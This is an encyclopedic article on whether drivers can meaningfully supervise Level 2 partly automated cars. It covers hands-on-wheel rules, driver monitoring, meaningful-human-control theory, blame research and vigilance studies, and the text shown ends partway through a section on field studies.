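# Hands-on-wheel rules, turn signals and driver monitoring: can a driver meaningfully supervise a partly automated car?

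## The driver's job when the car steers itself

A partly automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for long stretches, but the person behind the wheel must keep watching the road and step in when something goes wrong. The law still treats that person as the driver. Regulators and carmakers try to keep drivers supervising the car by requiring hands on the steering wheel, having drivers command or approve manoeuvres (often with the turn signal), and aiming a camera at their eyes. People who study these systems disagree about how much these measures help drivers catch the car's mistakes.

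### Who does what at each level

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, is the usual source of terms for driving automation. Better known as J3016, it defines six levels. At Level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with momentary help such as emergency braking. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task. A Level 3 system still needs a person who will take over on request, whereas a Level 4 system can bring the car to a safe stop without one. Both work only under set conditions, such as certain roads or weather, while Level 5 has no such limits.

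The "whole driving task" includes steering, accelerating, braking, spotting other road users and obstacles, recognising what they are, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. A Level 2 system does some of this, since it has to detect the lane lines and the car in front to steer at all. But it cannot recognise or respond to some events, and because nobody can list those events in advance, the driver in practice has to watch for and respond to everything.

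SAE calls its levels technical rather than legal, so they do not settle who is responsible. At Level 2, the driver stays responsible throughout under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international approval rules for Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS). The regulation comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply in the European Union and many other countries, but not in the United States. In InsideEVs' *Mercedes' Answer To Tesla FSD Requires Hands On The Wheel*, Mercedes chief technology officer Jörg Burzer says "you are responsible" at Level 2, while the car and its software are responsible at Level 3. That is a carmaker's summary, and the legal position at Level 3 depends on the country.

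| | Partial automation (Level 2) | Conditional automation (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road? | The driver, at all times | The system |
| Who must notice that the system has reached its limits? | The driver, whether or not a warning comes | The system, which must then request a takeover in good time |
| Who must notice an obvious fault in the car, such as a burst tyre? | The driver | The person in the driver's seat |
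| Who steps in? | The driver, at once | The person in the driver's seat, while the system drives on for at least several seconds |
| Who is responsible? | The driver | It depends on national law |

A Level 3 user does not have to watch anything but does have to be receptive, which explains the third row. SAE International gives the example of a person who can hear a fire alarm and respond without having watched it. A Level 2 driver has to monitor, which means looking for trouble before any alarm sounds.

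A level also describes what the manufacturer intends the person to do, so testing the car cannot establish its level. A driver who stops watching is therefore still the driver under SAE's definitions, as was a Tesla owner who told InsideEVs that he had managed to nap in a hat and sunglasses while the car drove. The levels also do not rank quality. A car that completes trip after trip without help is still Level 2 if its maker relies on the driver to catch what it misses. Mercedes describes its newest system as "Level 2 Plus Plus", a category SAE does not recognise. One of the people behind the standard told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, that either the car drives and the person is free to do other things, or the person is the driver, with nothing in between.

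### One motorway trip

The steps below describe a driver joining a motorway in a European car with a Level 2 system. They follow UNECE's rules as they first came into force in September 2024, when drivers still had to keep their hands on the wheel.

The system is off when the engine starts, whatever the driver chose last time, and the driver has to switch it on deliberately, for example by pressing a button. It then starts steering only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the car can monitor the driver, no relevant fault has shown up, and the system has not detected that it is outside the limits its manufacturer declared. Otherwise it stays in stand-by.

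Once active, the system holds the car in its lane, slows for bends and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver rests their hands on the wheel and has little steering to do. If a bend is too tight and a front tyre starts to cross the line, the system must keep assisting as far as it can and warn the driver.

In a driver-initiated lane change, the driver commands the manoeuvre, typically with the indicator stalk. The system may start it only if it has not found the driver to be disengaged and detects no risk of collision along the path. The indicator normally flashes for at least three seconds before the wheels reach the line. The car then crosses into the new lane and resumes lane keeping. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the system proposes the lane change and waits for the driver's approval. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives notice and then goes ahead unless the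 driver intervenes.

A few minutes later the driver picks up a phone and starts to read. Within seconds an eyes-on request appears on the display, usually with a sound or a vibration. If the driver keeps reading, the warning grows more insistent and then becomes an instruction to take the wheel. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a stop. A driver who had let go of the wheel would have received a hands-on request first.

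Suppose this driver looks up in time and sees a strip of torn tyre in the lane. The display gives no sign that the system has detected it. The driver turns the wheel and the car follows, because the driver's steering overrides the system. Overriding it may never require more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. The driver could also have braked harder than the system, which would then have left the speed to the driver until the driver reactivated it. The driver took over without a request from the system, after noticing the tyre and working out that the car was not going to deal with it.

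### Why the request often never comes

A system can warn only about what it detects. UNECE requires a Level 2 system to aim to detect its own limits and to notify the driver when it detects that it has passed one. But the rules also allow for declared limits that the system cannot detect. The manufacturer must document these and satisfy the approval authority that the system's inability to detect them does not affect safe operation. It probably could not do so without relying on an attentive driver.

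Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2020), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, call a driver's response prompted if the system has issued a notification, such as a collision warning or a message that it is switching off. A response is unprompted if the driver alone detects the need to act. They also distinguish a system limitation, which the manufacturer has declared (often in the owner's manual), from a silent failure, in which the system does not work as intended. The difference matters to engineers and courts, but the two can look identical to the driver, since the car keeps driving and no warning light appears. SAE International does not count system limitations as system failures, because its definition excludes temporary lapses caused by the design limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 system.

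The test-track scenario that Pipkorn and colleagues analysed shows how little time a driver can have to take over. A car is following another at up to 70 km/h when the car in front swerves out of the lane, revealing a stationary object about three seconds ahead. In the experiment, the following car neither braked nor warned its driver. The drivers had heard beforehand that the system might not handle objects in the lane, so this was a limitation and not a malfunction. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers in the United States, describes the Level 2 driver's duty as being ready to take control "with or without warning".

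The definition of Level 3 includes the request to take over. The system has to monitor its own limits, alert the person in time, and keep driving for at least several seconds while they get ready. SAE International gives the example of a traffic-jam system that hands the car over when it reaches a crash scene it cannot steer around. A Level 3 system could also miss something, but it would then have failed at its own task, whereas catching what a Level 2 system misses is already the driver's task. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Philip Koopman writes that Level 2 safety therefore depends on whether the human supervisor can intervene effectively when it matters, which he says is harder than it sounds.

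### Hands, eyes and mind

A driver can be engaged in driving physically, visually and cognitively. Physical engagement means having hands on the steering wheel; UNECE calls its absence "motoric disengagement". Visual engagement means looking at the parts of the scene that matter for driving at that moment, which do not include the instrument panel. A camera system estimates this from the direction of the eyes or the position of the head. Cognitive engagement means understanding what is happening on the road and whether it calls for action.

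These often go together, which makes it tempting to treat one as evidence of the others. Each can occur alone:

- A driver holds the wheel with one hand and reads a text message held in the other. The hands are engaged and nothing else is.
- A driver sits with both hands in the lap, gazing straight down the road and rehearsing a difficult conversation. Only the eyes are engaged, and a brake light ahead may take a while to mean anything.
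- A driver with hands off the wheel glances at the navigation screen for a second, having just checked the mirrors and seen that the lorry on the right is about to pull out. For that second only the mind is on the road.

The last driver is not necessarily doing anything wrong. SAE International points out that people driving by hand also look away briefly to read a sign or tune the radio, and that monitoring the road does not require watching it constantly. But drivers still need to understand what is happening on the road while they look away, and that understanding quickly becomes outdated.

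Test-track experiments suggest that drivers can have their hands on the wheel without being mentally ready to act. In the experiments that Pipkorn and colleagues drew on, about a third of the drivers hit a stationary object, and the share was similar whether or not they had been told to hold the wheel. Most of those who crashed said afterwards that they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late.

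Cognitive engagement makes the other two kinds useful, but no sensor measures it directly. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to its rules that driver monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot currently assess cognitive disengagement.

### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers often describe the same problem with a term borrowed from control engineering, where a "loop" is the cycle of sensing a change and correcting for it. Authors had used "out of the loop" loosely, sometimes for drivers who had let go of the wheel and sometimes for drivers who had stopped paying attention. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, a group from universities, research institutes and carmakers, proposed definitions that keep the two apart:

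- In the loop: in physical control of the car and monitoring the driving situation.
- On the loop: not in physical control, but monitoring the situation.
- Out of the loop: not monitoring the situation, with or without physical control.

By this account, someone steering an ordinary car while lost in thought is out of the loop. Monitoring requires the driver to pay attention and to understand how the situation is going to develop, including what the automated system is likely to do next.

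A Level 2 driver doing the job properly is usually on the loop. Merat and colleagues treat being in, on and out of the loop as regions of a continuum, though, and a system that steers while feeding some force back through the wheel may keep the driver partly in the loop. Resting a hand on a wheel that a motor turns is physical engagement, but it is doubtful whether it amounts to physical control, which Merat and colleagues define as a direct coupling between what the driver perceives and how the driver steers or brakes. In manual driving, steering round a bend requires looking regularly at the road, both near and far, so controlling the car keeps the driver monitoring. Once the car steers itself, the driver has to keep monitoring without that help.

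### The main systems in late 2026

The best-known products are all Level 2, so their drivers have the same basic duty to watch the road and step in. The products differ mainly in where drivers may take their hands off the wheel.

- Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised): the driver must supervise actively at all times, but in the United States may take the hands off on city streets as well as highways.
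- General Motors' Super Cruise, introduced in 2017 as a hands-free system for mapped highways: the driver may let go of the wheel there, but must keep watching the road.
- Ford's BlueCruise, introduced in 2021 on similar terms: hands may come off on approved highway sections, and eyes must stay on the road.
- Mercedes' MB.Drive Assist Pro, due in many of the company's models in early 2027: the driver must supervise throughout and keep a hand on the wheel everywhere except on controlled-access highways.

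On its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, Tesla promises a car that can drive "almost anywhere" but also states that the features do not replace the driver. German officials found the name somewhat misleading, and in October 2026, according to Engadget's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*, Tesla began selling the system in Germany and other European countries as Tesla Assisted Driving. The driver's duty did not change with the name. According to UA.News' *Tesla renames Full Self-Driving in Europe after German objections*, the German transport ministry holds that the driver must constantly watch the road and bears full responsibility.

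Burzer defended the Mercedes rule to InsideEVs, saying that city streets are far more chaotic than highways and that European customers like having a hands-on-wheel requirement in town. Some Tesla owners told the same outlet they would see the requirement as a step backwards. Mercedes briefly sold a Level 3 system in the United States that let drivers stop watching the road, but has since phased it out.

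## What would make supervision meaningful

Lawmakers can make a driver responsible for a partly automated car by regulation, but that doesn't ensure that the driver is in control of it. Philosophers and engineers discuss this problem under the name "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners argued that people, not software, should control decisions to use lethal force. Many governments and scholars agreed but lacked a detailed theory of what such control requires. The term still has no universally accepted definition, according to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025).

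Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed a theory that other researchers have since applied to cars. They start by observing that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. Someone may be present and able to act, yet only press a button whenever a light comes on. Someone else may have real influence over a machine but misjudge what it can do, or be in no state to respond. Blaming someone in that position may be unfair, and courts may find it hard to hold them responsible.

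### Tracking and tracing

The theory adapts an idea from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to people and machines acting together, and propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Doing the right thing once does not show this, because tracking also requires that the system would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Suppose a car stops for a child at a zebra crossing. If it stopped because it detected a person, it was tracking the reason for stopping. If it has only learnt to stop at painted stripes, it may hit a child who crosses twenty metres further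 on. The system includes the driver and the road as well as the car, so a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still satisfy tracking on a road with no cyclists.

Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be in control at the moment of the crash. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely by then, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

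Tracing requires the same person to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes a case in which neither the manufacturer nor the driver meets this condition. The manufacturer knows the limits of the system, and perhaps those of human drivers, but uses its terms and conditions to pass all responsibility to the driver. The driver accepts the responsibility but badly overestimates what the car can do.

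### Why obeying the driver is not enough

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply tracking to cars that switch between manual and automated driving. They order reasons by how closely each one bears on the car's movements. Wanting to brake now is a "proximal" reason, and wanting to get home safely is a more "distal" one. Traffic laws and a society's values are even more distal.

Their main example is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, hit a lorry crossing its path. The car responded well to proximal reasons, in that it would have slowed down if the driver had braked in time. But it did not respond to the driver's broader intention to arrive safely. Its sensors failed to recognise the lorry. It also could not detect that the driver would fail to step in, so it did not slow down and pull over beforehand. This gives driver monitoring a purpose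 beyond enforcing rules, since a car that can detect when its driver has stopped supervising can do something else to keep them safe.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more human control, and that better automation can sometimes increase it. They illustrate this with a fictional driver, John, who wants to drive past an accident. His car takes the controls from him and pulls over, because the law obliges him to help. They do not advocate such cars, but on their account lawmakers could have meaningful human control over John's car. John himself controls nothing at that moment, so a theory of control over the whole traffic system is not enough by itself to determine whether the driver is supervising the car.

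Philosophers also disagree about which reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals if the people behind it have those goals. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* defends the stricter view that the system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against an action. A car that speeds past a school because its driver is late does what the driver wants but fails this requirement. The dispute matters less for supervision, because a driver who is about to hit something nearly always both wants to avoid it and has good reason to.

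### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to guide the design of a car. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes four more practical properties. One of its running examples is a car that can complete whole trips by itself. The driver need not hold the wheel but must supervise constantly.

- The designers state where the system can operate and where it morally ought to. They call this its moral operational design domain. In a car, it has to balance reasons such as safety, travel time and independence for older people.
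- The human and the machine have compatible pictures of each other and of the situation. If the driver believes the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, nobody is.
- People have the ability and the authority to act on their responsibility.
- Every action of the system has an identifiable link to human decisions. The people who made those decisions knew at the time that they were responsible for them, and investigators can find the decisions afterwards.

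The third property comes with a rule, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Authority here means being permitted and enabled to take control, while ability covers perceiving the situation, deciding what to do and doing it, including having the time and tools. A Level 2 driver has full authority because they may brake or steer whenever they like. If they have lost track of the traffic, or if the car alerts them only at the last second, their ability is less than their authority. By this rule their responsibility should then fall too, but the law leaves it unchanged.

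Researchers have started to check real systems against these ideas. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. Tracking fell short where the cars did not meet drivers' expectations of safety, such as in bad weather or on poor roads. Tracing depended on how consistently drivers followed the safety instructions, how confident they were and which of the two systems they were using. The interviewers recruited mainly through Tesla interest groups and did not ask directly about meaningful human control, so the results are better evidence of what keen users experience than of how often control fails. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study in which 24 drivers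 were asked questions based on the last three of the four properties.

### A test with five conditions

The theory covers everyone from the programmer to the legislator. To judge a rule about hands, turn signals or cameras, it helps to have something narrower that applies to one driver and one dangerous moment. The following test is this reference's own synthesis, and none of the works above proposes it in this form. A driver's supervision is meaningful if:

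1. The driver notices the problem, whether or not the car gives a warning.
2. The driver understands that the car will not deal with it and that they need to act.
3. Enough time is left to act.
4. The controls obey the driver.
5. It is fair to hold the driver answerable for the outcome.

Noticing, understanding and having time are parts of what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call ability. In practice, authority means that the controls respond to the driver, which is also necessary for the car to track the driver's proximal reasons. The requirement that the driver be fairly answerable comes from tracing. The driver must have been in a position to know the car's limits and their own role. If one of the other conditions failed, the driver is fairly answerable only if the failure also resulted from something they chose.

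The motorway driver who looked up from a phone and saw a strip of torn tyre met the first four conditions. They saw the tyre, worked out that the car would not avoid it, and had a few seconds to act, and the car responded to the steering wheel. Had they looked up two seconds later, they might have had too little time, but they would still have been answerable because they had chosen to read the phone. If the tyre had instead come off the lorry in front a moment before the car reached it, no driver could have reacted in time, and it would be unfair to blame this one.

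A driver has to meet all of the first four conditions to avoid a crash, so small weaknesses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers notice nine in ten problems, understand nine in ten of those they notice, and have adequate time and adequate controls in nine in ten of the remaining cases at each step. They would deal with 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66 of the problems, or about two in three. A rule that improves only one condition would therefore have a limited effect, since even perfect controls would raise the share to only about 0.73.

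### Responsibility, override and compliance

Drivers can be legally responsible without meeting any of the first four conditions, as the Tesla owner who napped at the wheel was.

Being able to override the car satisfies only the fourth condition. UNECE's limit on the force needed to overrule the steering helps a driver who has already decided to steer, but not one who has not seen the obstacle, as in the 2016 crash, where the brakes would have worked.

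A driver who complies with a monitoring rule, and whose hands and eyes never trigger a warning, may still not be following the traffic. Inspectors can check whether a warning appears after the prescribed number of seconds, but they cannot so easily check whether the driver who receives it is overseeing anything. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), effective human oversight is a key example of a legal requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle.

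### What the EU's AI Act asks of human overseers

That problem arises from Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The article requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the legal text, and *Human Oversight*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, summarises the five abilities that overseers must have. These abilities only partly match the five-condition test.

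| Condition for meaningful supervision | Nearest ability in Article 14 |
|---|---|
| Notices the problem | Monitor the system and detect anomalies; stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it |
| Understands that action is needed | Understand the system's capacities and limitations; interpret its output correctly |
| Has time to act | None |
| Has controls that obey | Disregard, override or reverse the output; stop the system safely |
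| Can fairly be held answerable | None |

The list leaves out time, which matters even if one could argue that the article implies a time condition because nobody can properly monitor or override a system without enough time. An official reviewing an automated decision on paper can often put it aside until the next day, whereas the test-track drivers in the previous section had about three seconds.

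Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the Act can class an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a vehicle that needs type approval, but only certain provisions then apply directly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists those provisions for the product group that includes vehicles, and Article 14 is not among them.

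It can still influence cars indirectly. Article 109, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 109 Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2019/2144*, requires certain detailed EU rules on AI safety components in vehicles to take "into account" the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 109* page shows that the July amendment kept this provision. Future vehicle rules might therefore borrow from Article 14, but for now no carmaker has to show that its drivers have the five abilities.

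### The moral crumple zone

If drivers are responsible for more than they can control, one might expect them to take the blame for other people's decisions. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this is what happens to the human operators of automated systems. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology. The argument has four premises:

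1. Several parties share control over an automated system. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, designers had given the control room no direct reading of a crucial water level, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters.
2. Automation leaves the operator with a job that people do badly, which is to take over suddenly in an emergency. Awareness drops and skills fade while the machine is in charge. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed over to the pilots. They misread the situation, and all 228 people on board died.
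3. Formal responsibility stays with the operator anyway. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. They also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.
4. After a highly publicised accident, news coverage concentrates on the nearest human. Headlines about Three Mile Island spoke of human error, while some articles mentioned the design of the control room only near the end.

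Elish concludes that operators take on blame out of proportion to their control, while the technology keeps its reputation.

The third premise applies to cars almost unchanged. Under SAE International's definitions, a Level 2 system that misses something beyond its design limits has not failed, so only the driver can have failed. Elish also mentions a 2015 Tesla proposal to have the driver "sign off" on each automated lane change with the turn signal. A driver who approves a manoeuvre this way becomes easier to blame for it, whether or not they looked first.

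The premise about news coverage has weaker support, because it rests on a few well-known accidents, described mostly through the American press, and Elish gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and *The New York Times* blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that by the time the story came out, months of inquiries had already placed the blame on the manufacturer. A driver whose car fails to detect an obstacle gets no warning either, but the obstacle is in plain view, so the driver is much easier to blame than a Therac-25 technician.

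Blame that falls on an operator can also be deserved. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief still suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault. The safety driver may have been watching a streamed programme, and if so, the driver was partly responsible. Elish's argument is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, so court verdicts neither confirm nor refute it.

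### An experiment on blaming the driver

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people consider a driver's ability when they assign blame. They recruited 250 licensed drivers online and gave each of them one of five short stories at random. In every story, a driver called Robyn has been supervising a partly automated "Robocar" for a long time without trouble. The car then encounters an unfamiliar situation and signals Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to take over, and the car crashes.

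The stories differ in what Robyn was doing beforehand: paying full attention, looking for a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading news articles or daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware Robyn was, how able Robyn was to take control, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the crash. The analysis covered 238 people and excluded twelve who had failed attention checks.

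Participants put most of the blame on Robyn, the driver. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility was 65.4 points lower than Robyn's, and the manufacturer's was 55.6 points lower. Participants recognised that distraction made Robyn less aware, and that a less aware driver is less able to take over. Yet their ratings of Robyn's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they thought Robyn was (a coefficient of 0.07, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.23). They also didn't shift blame to the car or its manufacturer when they thought Robyn was less able to act.

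Some of this is reasonable. Robyn chose to read the news and is answerable for being unready, just as a drunk driver is answerable for choosing to drink. Many participants reasoned this way, saying that Robyn had decided to use the system, knew or should have known that it could fail, and was supposed to supervise it. But nobody chooses to daydream, and the participants blamed Robyn about as much for daydreaming as for reading or looking for a podcast. That is harder to justify, and it fits Elish's picture even though the participants had not read any newspaper's view of who was to blame.

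The study's title refers to crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", but the stories in the experiment left out whether an attentive Robyn could have prevented the crash, so participants had to guess. They gave similar reasons whether or not Robyn's distraction was deliberate, and may not have thought much about the difference. Most had little experience with partly automated cars: 137 of the 250 had never driven one, and 64 had done so only rarely. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants how hard it is to supervise automation, and leave open whether that would change their judgments.

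### Whether responsibility keeps drivers attentive

Defenders of the present rules can reply that responsibility also influences drivers before a crash. Drivers who know they will have to answer for whatever the car does have a reason to put the phone away, and they would have less of one if the carmaker took the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come close to this reply. For them, tracing requires that somebody is "capable and motivated" to prevent harm, not just that somebody can be blamed for it.

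The reply is plausible for things that drivers decide to do, such as picking up a phone. But neither the experiment with Robyn nor the theory of tracing tests it, and there are reasons to expect a limited effect. Drivers risk their own lives in a crash, so the threat of legal blame adds to an already strong motive. A motivated driver can still drift into a daydream without noticing. As Beckers and colleagues point out, even highly trained pilots struggle to supervise an autopilot for long periods. Motivation also doesn't give a driver more time to react once an obstacle has appeared.

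If responsibility makes people careful, it should also make carmakers careful, and carmakers can change the warnings, the driver monitoring and the name of the product. Placing all the responsibility on the driver removes that incentive. Even for assisted cruise control, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for psychological and social research into whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part in practice, so that regulators can judge whether it is reasonable to expect this of them.

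## How well drivers keep watching

A Level 2 driver can catch what the car misses only if they are watching. In laboratory tests, people get worse at watching within minutes. On real roads, most studies find that drivers look away more and do other things more often while the car steers, though some careful studies find little difference. No field study has recorded enough emergencies to show how often drivers fail to notice one.

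### From radar screens to motorways

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators hunting submarines missed more echoes as their watch went on. He had people watch a pointer move around a plain dial in equal steps, one per second, and press a key when it occasionally moved two steps at once. In a two-hour session they missed roughly one in six double steps during the first half-hour, and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

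Mackworth attributed the decrement to adverse working conditions, and later researchers have tried to identify which conditions matter. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists long sessions, dull tasks, rare signals and badly designed displays among the candidates. Supervising a Level 2 car on a quiet motorway involves at least the first three. But watching a road is more varied than watching a dial, and Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic decrement and the tasks researchers had used to study vigilance in driving. Mackworth's result is a reason to expect drivers' vigilance to decline too, but we can't use it to estimate by how much.

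In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper mainly about industrial plants, another psychologist, Lisanne Bainbridge, pointed out that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask people to check that the machine does it properly. Designers also leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest, even though the operator's skills fade from lack of practice.

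Improving the system can make drivers monitor it less well, because they see fewer failures to learn from. When a car needs correcting twice a year rather than every few minutes, its driver has to watch for months without any visible reason. Biondi, Horrey and Donmez (2023), in *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, point out that researchers had seen these problems in aviation decades before carmakers sold Level 2 systems.

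### Why attention lapses

Drivers stop noticing things for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Boredom is the most familiar reason drivers stop paying attention. In *Underload on the Road*, McWilliams and Ward (2021) argue that a partly automated car demands so little on a motorway that drivers can slip into "cognitive underload" and respond less well to threats. Their thoughts may wander while their eyes stay on the road. A bored driver needs more to do, preferably something connected with driving, such as sharing the steering.

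Watching can also wear people out. On this view, searching for something rare uses up attention faster than the brain can restore it, so the driver needs relief. That could mean shorter spells of supervision, or a system that works only on roads where there is less to check. Extra duties would make the fatigue worse.

Researchers have long argued over which of these accounts is right. *Boring but demanding* (Mishler and Chen, 2023) found evidence for both in an experiment on partly automated driving. Participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly over time, but the decline was milder among those who occasionally switched to a task unrelated to driving. A driving-related task did not help as much. This is awkward for regulators, since eyes-on requests are meant to prevent drivers from taking such breaks on the road.

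Some drivers are already sleepy, but steering by hand masks it. In the experiments in *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness relative to manually controlled driving*, participants took a five-minute reaction test after each drive. Of those who drove without music, 72% reacted more slowly after supervising a self-driving car than after driving themselves. The average difference was only about 16 milliseconds in one experiment and 22 in the other, and only the 22-millisecond difference was statistically significant. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 60 centimetres in that time, so the delay itself hardly matters, but it is a sign that these drivers were closer to falling asleep. Warnings to hold the wheel or watch the road can't replace the sleep they need.

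The remaining cause is trust, because an alert, rested driver may still look away if the automation has always worked. Psychologists call it complacency when a driver checks less than they should. In a 1993 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants whose system had been consistently reliable missed far more of its failures than those whose system had been erratic. The effect disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task, which suggests that they had shifted their attention to other tasks rather than run out of it.

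Another psychologist, Neville Moray, objected that checking a reliable machine less often can be sensible. But drivers can't tell from experience how reliable the car is. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 500. After 200 trips, about two out of three drivers would never have seen one (0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67), and their experience would give them good reason to think the car can be left alone. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* makes the related point that trust may grow when a system needs only occasional intervention. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, cite earlier work in which people who trusted automation more watched the road less. Taking a break won't make these drivers trust the car less, but accurate information about what it misses might, as might seeing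 it fail in training.

### Forty minutes in a simulator

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the vigilance decrement appears when people supervise a car. According to the press release *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), 22 young adults sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They passed vehicles waiting at junctions and had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever one was stopped in a dangerous position, which the car could not detect. By the end of the drive, they detected 30% fewer of these hazards than at the start and reacted more slowly. They described the task as difficult and stressful.

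A follow-up by the same team used 60 licensed drivers, most of them students, and varied how hard the monitoring task was. Rice University (2019) reported that accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over the 40 minutes, and that even in the first ten minutes drivers caught at best about 88% of the hazards. Nearly all of the decline came between the first and second ten-minute periods. Drivers also did worse when vehicles appeared more often or on an unpredictable side of the road. That fits the idea that watching wears people out, since bored drivers should have done better with more to look at.

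The task was very unlike ordinary supervision, however. The simulated road was straight and foggy, and a stopped vehicle appeared every two or four seconds and stayed in view for about a third of a second. Dangerous vehicles were also rarer in the main drive (about 5%) than in the practice drive (10%). Participants may have learnt this and become more reluctant to press the button. They also pressed it less often for safe vehicles, so some of the drop in detections may reflect this reluctance rather than poorer watching.

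Neither experiment shows that people would have done better driving by hand. In a third, published in 2022, the team gave 26 people the same kind of detection task and had some of them drive manually. The manual drivers' performance held steady over time, while those in the partly automated car became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones and raised more false alarms. This comparison with manual driving is the one that matters for Level 2, though the size of the difference is uncertain with so few people.

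An experiment on real roads, described by Biondi and colleagues, offers some support as well. People drove a Tesla, a Cadillac, a Volvo and a Nissan, both manually and with Level 2 automation on, while responding to a regular signal. Their reactions slowed more over time with the automation on. The size of the effect varied with the car, so the system's design seems to matter too.

### What drivers do on real roads

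Researchers usually take away participants' phones in vigilance experiments. But drivers in their own cars can relieve their boredom, and field studies mostly record how they choose to do so.

The most recent comparison, *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, May 2026), combined four sets of recordings of everyday driving, one of which came from cars without automation. Drivers did other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off. Drivers without Level 2 experience also took longer over tasks on the centre screen and instrument panel than experienced drivers.

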